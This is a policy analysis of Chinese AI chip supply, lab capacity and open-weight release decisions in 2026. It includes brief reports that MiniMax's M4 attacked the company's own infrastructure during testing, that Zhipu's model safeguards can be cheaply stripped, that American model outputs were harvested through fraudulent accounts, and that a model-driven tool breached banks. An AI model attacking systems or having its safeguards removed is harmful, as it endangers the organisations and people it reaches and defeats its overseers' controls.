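Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and that access can be withdrawn. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended global access to Mythos and Fable after the American government imposed export controls on them (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but a lab can't distill a model that its developer keeps private.

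Beijing or the market could also concentrate chips in a few companies. A country that makes over a million accelerators a year could supply one lab with 100,000 of them, as long as it doesn't spread them evenly over dozens of developers. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs suggests that some concentration is already happening.

The last option is to move inference to Ascends and keep Nvidia chips for training. If a lab spends a third of its Nvidia time serving users, moving that work to Ascends gives it 50 percent more Nvidia time for research. Much of reinforcement learning is also inference. If reinforcement learning and evaluation take 35 percent of the research compute, moving them too would give pretraining and other experiments about 2.3 times their original Nvidia time. This is an upper limit, because reinforcement learning also includes updating the weights, which is training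 work and suits Ascends less well.

### Inference on Ascends at DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek has already moved part of its service to Ascend chips. Its DeepInfer software runs on both Ascend 950s and Nvidia chips and handles large-scale user traffic for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. This lets DeepSeek send users to Ascends when it needs the Nvidia chips for something else. Smaller companies can reuse the code, but the published version supports only offline inference, which processes work in batches when no user is waiting for a response.

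The economics look very good for DeepSeek. By its own figures, the company earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour from each Ascend card at its lower off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT bought at the September price of $37,255 would pay for itself in 88 days of continuous use, not counting electricity, the rest of the server and staff. Other companies may not find enough customers to keep their cards that busy, but if they can, inference could shift to Ascends without a government order.

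MiniMax went further and designed M4 around the shortage of memory. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone fill 20 of the 144-gigabyte 950DTs. The chips also have to store a key-value (KV) cache for each user, which holds data the model has computed for every earlier token. With inputs of up to a million tokens, the memory these caches take up can limit the number of users per chip long before computing speed does.

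MiniMax's new attention method, MSA2, shares cached data between parts of the model and reads only the blocks of earlier text that seem relevant. This cuts the cache per token to a quarter of its previous size. A companion system, MFlashKV, moves most of the cache from HBM to solid-state drives, which are far slower but cheap and plentiful. To hide the delay, the model predicts which blocks a layer will need and loads them while the chip is working on the previous layer. MiniMax reports that prefill is 4.48 times as fast as in its previous version and decode is 8 times as fast.

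Its most striking result compares M4 on Huawei's 950DT with Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300. At 100 tokens per second, M4 had three times the throughput, although the 950DT has half the GB300's memory and 13 percent of its arithmetic speed. The result shows that good design can make up for much weaker hardware in inference, where memory is usually the limit. It doesn't show that the 950DT is the faster chip, because the two models differ and M4's lighter attention would presumably help it on Nvidia hardware as well.

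M4 is weaker evidence that domestic chips can handle training. Its developers say the cheap throughput let them do large-scale reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) likewise describes the chips' role as inference. Saving on the KV cache does not reduce the matrix multiplications that dominate pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model a lot. 机器之心 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the AECI, an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. Chinese labs can seek similar gains with chips that are poor at pretraining. But the 950DT suits reinforcement learning better than the 950PR does, so HBM is again the constraint.

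### Fewer experiments and bigger rivals

A laboratory with few chips can run few experiments, and this may hurt it more than a small final run does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With equal staff and a tenth of the compute, a lab would progress at about 35 percent of its rival's speed (0.1^0.45). To match that speed through labour alone, it would need 6.6 times as many equally good researchers. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula describes discovery, so it overstates the handicap of a lab that mostly copies. But copying gets harder as leading companies publish less. AI systems also now do some of the research labour, and they need chips to run, so a chip shortage reduces both the labour and compute terms in the formula.

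American laboratories are also expanding quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, while Huawei's chip production was expected to slightly less than double in 2026. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth $800 billion for chips, Downing reports.

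The gap between individual American and Chinese laboratories is smaller than national totals suggest, because much American computing power belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI thinks that the leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. They can therefore keep growing faster than the world's chip supply for a few years by taking a larger share of it. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes, a limit that Chinese laboratories already face.

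Labs also need the same chips to serve users. A 10^26 run in FP8 would take about 93 million chip-hours on 950DTs at 30 percent utilisation. If customers would have paid DeepSeek's hourly rate for all that time, the run would cost $1.6 billion in lost revenue, more than ten times what the same run would cost on H100s at $2 an hour. The true cost is probably lower, because customers are unlikely to buy that many hours. But a company that can earn back the price of a chip in three months has a strong reason to sell its time instead of using it for an experiment that may fail. Successful models strengthen that reason by bringing in more users.

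M4 users experience scarce capacity as long waits. One user, 有机大橘子, praised the model's low price but found that its lengthy reasoning made even a simple web page take ten minutes or more. This reasoning improves the answers but requires more decoding compute for each customer.

### The gap in late 2026

M4 is a useful test because it is recent and its developer has been open about its limits. The reviewer 有机大橘子 reports that it scored 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm. That tied it with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model and put it twelfth overall, behind eleven closed models. In the reviewer's own tests, M4 made a worse skiing game than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and its visual design was clearly worse than Fable's.

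A ranking shows that a gap exists but not how long it would take to close. To estimate that, analysts need a common scale, like the one Ho and colleagues built, to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Users' impressions give a rougher estimate. Developers judged LongCat-2.0 close to Claude Opus 4.6 for work with tools, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, almost five months before LongCat-2.0. LongCat-2.0 was weaker on other tasks, so the gap is probably at least about five months.

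If Opus 4.6 took 10^26 operations, ten times as many as LongCat-2.0, the sixfold rate of progress implies a longer lag, of 15 months. Either Opus 4.6 took far fewer operations, or Meituan made up much of the difference by learning from others, or both. Anthropic's statement that many of its models were well below 10^26 supports the first explanation. Either explanation casts some doubt on a policy that relies on limiting the size of Chinese training runs.

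M4's own run was probably also well below 10^26. If MiniMax pretrained it on 40 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meituan used, pretraining took

6 × 6.6 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations,

and reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.9 × 10^25. At 30 percent utilisation, 50,000 910Cs could do that in under three weeks. A shortage of chips for the final run is therefore unlikely to be what kept M4 in twelfth place.

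MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, nevertheless called limited compute the biggest constraint in building M4 when he scored the model 50 out of 100 on December 6, Chi and Xu report. MiniMax also names HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its research. Yan's complaint fits the calculation if the missing compute is for experiments, longer reinforcement learning and bigger models that MiniMax never attempted. He also has reasons to stress the shortage, since it makes M4 look more impressive and is easier to admit than a mistake.

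MiniMax's previous model, M3, was a failure, after which the company put all its staff on language models and rebuilt about 80 percent of its technical infrastructure, according to 凤凰网科技. Yan says that M4's overall efficiency rose 55-fold in the two months before its release. Such a large and rapid gain suggests that the earlier system used its hardware very inefficiently. Part of the gap with American models came from engineering problems that MiniMax could fix without new chips. It has now fixed some of them and can't expect another 55-fold gain from the same source.

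Comparisons between released models also make Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the AECI, while an internal model from November scores 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic can use the stronger model for its own research before anyone outside the company can test it or learn from its outputs. Anthropic said on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, but a pause that short does little to help a laboratory several months behind unless other American companies join it and extend it.

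## Counting who can produce frontier weights

Few organisations can train a frontier-class model, though many can run one. How many can train one matters to any developer considering keeping its weights private, because a rival may soon publish a similar model. The count depends heavily on the rules the analyst chooses.

### Rules for the count

A model's lag is the time since another developer first released a model with the same general ability. If frontier-class means a lag of three months or less, probably no Chinese developer qualifies, since their models seem to lag by at least about five months. A few might qualify if the cutoff is six months, and most of the large ones do if it is a year.

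The analyst also has to decide whether to count only developers that pretrained their own models. The Shenzhen engineers who post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced strong weights with about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, a number many companies could afford. But they could do so only because DeepSeek had published its model. A count meant to test whether withholding weights works should therefore include only developers that start from random weights. Distillation makes this distinction less clear, because a lab that pretrains its own model may still train it on a rival model's answers.

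Counting firms gives a different result from counting jurisdictions. Eight Chinese labs can each decide whether to publish their weights, but Beijing could overrule all of them at once. Counting firms is better for questions about competition, while counting jurisdictions is better for questions about what governments could prevent.

The table applies a strict rule and a loose one. Both require pretraining from scratch.

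| | Strict rule: lag of about six months or less | Added by the loose rule: lag of about a year or less |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta, SpaceXAI |
| China | MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meituan, Tencent |
| Elsewhere | none | possibly Mistral (France) |
| Total firms | 6 | 13 or 14 |
| Total jurisdictions | 2 | 2 or 3 |

The three American firms counted under the strict rule are the clearest entries because they make the strongest public models. The placement of Meta, SpaceXAI and Mistral is a judgement based on the scale of their training, and better test data could change it for any of them.

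MiniMax and Moonshot qualify because their models, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, tie for the top open-weight score on Artificial Analysis's index. Eleven closed models score higher, but they may come from fewer than eleven companies, since Anthropic and others each sell several. The case for Zhipu rests on a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Building exploits is only one skill, so Zhipu's general lag could be longer than five months. All three firms are close enough to the six-month cutoff that a careful measurement might exclude them.

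DeepSeek is the hardest company to place because its V4-Pro model dates from April, and a successor could easily move it into the strict column. Tencent launched Hy4 in November, as TechNode reported, and Meituan launched LongCat-2.5. ByteDance's place in the table is doubtful because one of its own managers acknowledged a fairly large gap with the frontier. The table leaves out China Telecom and Xiaomi, which has a trillion-parameter model according to Chang, because a model's size is poor evidence of its ability.

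### How many producers Huawei's chips could support

Most of these Chinese firms trained their models at least partly on Nvidia hardware. To estimate how many could continue on domestic chips alone, start with Huawei's expected output for 2026:

- The full output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Removing the 950PRs, which are poor training chips, leaves about 501,000.
- If 30 percent of the rest goes to training and research, that provides 150,000.
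- A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs is worth about 39,400.

The number of clusters is then

150,000 ÷ 39,400 ≈ 3.8,

or about four producers with one cluster each. At 30 percent utilisation, such a cluster finishes a run of 10^26 operations in 99 days, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the year for experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning.

The 30 percent is an assumption, and no Chinese source gives a national figure. DeepSeek plans to run models on 160,000 950DTs, which alone would take 16 percent of the 501,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

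| Assumption | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 3.8 |
| Huawei finishes 50,000 950DTs instead of 320,000 | 2.8 |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM count | 0.9 |
| 950PRs count too | 6.7 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips count too | 5.5 |
| 15% of chips go to training | 1.9 |
| 60% of chips go to training | 7.6 |
| Each producer needs 100,000 910Cs | 1.9 |
| Utilisation is 10%, and clusters grow to compensate | 1.3 |
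| Each producer needs a 10^27 run in the same time | 0.4 |

The number of producers depends most on the size of the training run. If a frontier-class model needs 10^27 operations, Huawei's 2026 output can't support even one producer under these assumptions. If 10^26 is still enough, most changes to the other assumptions leave between one and seven producers.

Rounding down to whole clusters also lowers the estimate. A developer would rather not mix chips that need different kernels and number formats in one run. There are enough 910Cs for 2.6 clusters and enough 950DTs for 1.2, so the supply makes two complete 910C clusters and one complete 950DT cluster.

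### Adding older and imported chips

Besides a single year's output, Chinese labs can use chips they already have and chips they import or rent. The next table applies the same 30 percent share to those chips. It leaves out the H20, which is weak at pretraining.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends in China by early 2026 | 700,000 | 5.3 |
| Legal Nvidia purchases to 2025, without H20s | 217,000 | 1.7 |
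| H200s delivered in 2026 | 30,000–100,000 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 5.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 7.8 |

Together with Huawei's 2026 output, these would make about 24 clusters. China has only about eight producers under the loose rule, so the total number of chips can't explain today's low count. Many of the chips are spread across sites too small for a large training run, and some belong to companies that don't develop models. A serious developer also wants more than one cluster, as MiniMax's complaints about limited compute suggest.

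Imports and rentals account for about 15 of the 24 clusters. Losing all the rented chips would leave 16 clusters, still more than the number of current producers. The American rule on remote access could therefore slow Chinese labs' experiments a good deal without leaving any of them unable to produce frontier weights.

### How chips reach Chinese labs

Huawei can't fill all its orders, so its choices partly determine who can train on Ascends. The 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huxiu reports that Eric Xu of Huawei later said the company had no plans for a full expansion overseas. Price also limits who can buy the chips. Quotes for a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by the autumn.

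DeepSeek seems to have preferential access to Huawei's chips. Its reported order of 160,000 950DTs is half of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei will probably deliver much of it in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, which is less than half the price Huawei was quoting in September. DeepSeek may have a discount, or the estimate may use an old price. Hess writes that DeepSeek is reportedly closer to Huawei than a typical customer is to its supplier. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

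Other large companies spread their purchases. ByteDance buys from Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, while Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips. A lab that Huawei serves last can still get domestic hardware, but its engineers may have to support several kinds of chip.

The government influences allocation in less direct ways. It decides which companies may import H200s, and it owns China Telecom, the developer of Xing4. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers bear heavy losses. But there is little public evidence of a formal quota for Ascends, and commercial ties could explain DeepSeek's position just as well as official favour could.

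Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of 910Cs by September 17. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, enough for seven clusters of 50,000. Most of these chips are probably spread among many customers and already in use running models. A government that wanted more producers of frontier weights, or stronger ones, could gain a lot by pooling existing chips.

### Three cases for domestic supply

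From 2027 the number of good training chips will depend mainly on CXMT. The cases below count only Ascends with Chinese HBM. In the second and third cases, customers run their models mostly on 950PRs and later chips with slow memory, which lets labs use 60 percent of the better chips for training.

| Case | H100-equivalents a year | Share for training | Clusters for 10^26 runs | Clusters for 10^27 runs |
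|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stalls | 200,000 | 30% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Supply supports a few favoured labs | 330,000 | 60% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Supply supports many labs | 1,000,000 | 60% | 15 | 1.5 |

**Supply stalls.** If CXMT's expansion runs six months late in 2027 and its yields don't improve, Huawei could equip one new producer a year, most likely DeepSeek. The other Chinese labs would still have their Nvidia chips and older Ascends, but their clusters would become too small as the compute needed for a frontier-class model grew. The count would fall gradually as labs gave up pretraining and adapted other companies' models instead.

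In one scenario, CXMT expands on schedule and Huawei or the government steers the AI chips to a few favoured labs. Five clusters could support five labs with one each, or two labs with enough for an ambitious research programme. Giving each lab more would shorten China's lag but reduce the number of firms that could publish frontier weights. DeepSeek's order and its work with Huawei on chip design are early signs of this scenario.

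In the **many-labs** case, output reaches a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI expects for 2028. That would be enough for 15 clusters, more than the number of Chinese firms now competing to build frontier models. But it would support only one producer if those models came to need 10^27 operations. This case therefore requires CXMT to succeed in making high-bandwidth memory, and better methods to keep the training compute needed near 10^26 operations, as Kaplan thinks they might.

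In 2027, the outcome will likely fall between the first two cases because of CXMT's slow start. By 2028, the second case looks the most likely of the three because CXMT should have solved some of its production problems, but the strongest American models will probably have used well over 10^26 operations by then.

### From the count to withholding weights

An American developer might keep a model's weights private because they could help attackers. A common objection is that this achieves little because somebody else will publish an equivalent. That objection holds only if another producer exists, soon reaches the same capability, and publishes the weights.

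The premise that another producer exists holds today under either rule, and would probably hold for a year or two even if Huawei's production stalled. It is less certain how independent those producers are of American developers. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and says federal investigators found them using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. If that is right, an American developer that restricts access to its model as well as its weights also slows the rivals who might replace it. Such restrictions would delay Chinese labs more than stop them, because the labs would still have their own pretrained models and research staff.

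The second premise holds with a delay of several months. For example, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and about five months passed before an open model could do similar work in cybersecurity. Software companies could use those months to find and patch flaws. The same delay would help much less against a threat whose defences take years to build, such as a new pathogen.

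Whether Chinese developers will publish is the weakest of the three premises for dangerous capabilities, although it has held up well for ordinary ones.

### What Chinese labs publish

DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all came out in 2026 with open weights. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he asked for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) interprets this as a tension Beijing has not resolved.

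Webster also gives commercial reasons for openness, including one that comes from the chip shortage. A lab with few chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, and the lab still gains attention, investors and recruits. More Ascend chips could therefore make Chinese labs less open, because the labs could then sell access to their models themselves. DeepSeek's high earnings per card give it a reason to do so.

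Some labs already withhold their best work. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its first trillion-parameter model, only as a service, while in December it published a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the general release and will offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes, found serious flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's infrastructure.

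DeepSeek published a formal policy on December 3. For cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, it compares each new model with existing ones and assigns one of three levels:

| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
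| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), when DeepSeek tests a model it might release as open weights, it leaves out the safeguards it adds to its online service, because users of the weights won't have those safeguards. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. Outside experts join only when needed, so the review is mostly internal.

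The levels are relative to the current frontier, which limits how much DeepSeek would withhold under them. A model that matches what American companies sold five months ago is below that frontier, so it belongs in L2 however dangerous it is. The committee could still refuse to publish it after the extra risk analysis, but the strictest test would apply only once DeepSeek had caught up. As the American frontier advances, DeepSeek can publish more capable models without reaching L3. The policy therefore does most to weaken the objection to withholding in areas where DeepSeek is already close to the lead.

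### What Beijing allows

In July the Chinese government talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export-controlled technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

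The limits apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). M4 is larger than that, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 are smaller.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for future open-source releases, in most cases as soon as the company applies. The rules cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers but not selling access online. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

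Beijing is not blocking open weights now, but the licence system would give officials an easy way to block a particular model later. The draft also bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A general-purpose model as capable as M4 might fall into either category, and the ministry's explanation leaves unclear how it would treat such a model.

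Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could cause a crackdown. A strong open model helps people attack Chinese companies as much as American ones, so the case for control grows as Chinese models improve. He doubts that fear of dissidents will cause a crackdown, because the government already monitors the domestic internet closely.

A simple calculation shows why this decision matters more than the exact number of labs. Suppose there are n Chinese producers, each publishes a given capability with probability p, and Beijing forbids publication altogether with probability s. The chance that at least one publishes is

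(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

| | 3 producers | 8 producers |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, no chance of a ban | 88% | more than 99% |
| p = 50%, 30% chance of a ban | 61% | 70% |
| p = 10%, no chance of a ban | 27% | 57% |

The probabilities are only illustrative. When labs publish readily, going from three producers to eight changes little, and a state ban is the main thing that could keep the weights private. The number of producers matters more when each is reluctant to publish, as labs may become with their most dangerous models. In that case, domestic chip supply affects whether withholding works, because it helps determine whether China has three producers or eight.

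### The House chairs' report

American companies already depend on the openness of Chinese labs. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, published their findings on November 20, 2026 as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises some of what the companies told them:

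- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks one of them would take six months to replace.
- Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures reveal little about how widely Americans use these models.

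The chairs attribute this to price, flexibility and nearly frontier-level performance, and say that no American open model competes on all three. They regard open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. They cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms as evidence that developers are starting to charge.

The chairs' evidence of adoption is good because it comes from the companies' own records and briefings. It covers only three companies, which the chairs call "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Their claim about strategy is harder to assess. Chinese officials promote open source to gain influence, but a chip shortage would push labs towards publishing even without such a policy.

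The report also describes a case of misuse in which an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairs add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

American developers that withhold their weights will therefore lose business to Chinese developers, because some customers want a model they can download. The chairs want the United States to build its own open models. These models would only have to match the best Chinese open models to compete for customers like Airbnb, so American companies could publish them and still keep their most dangerous models private.
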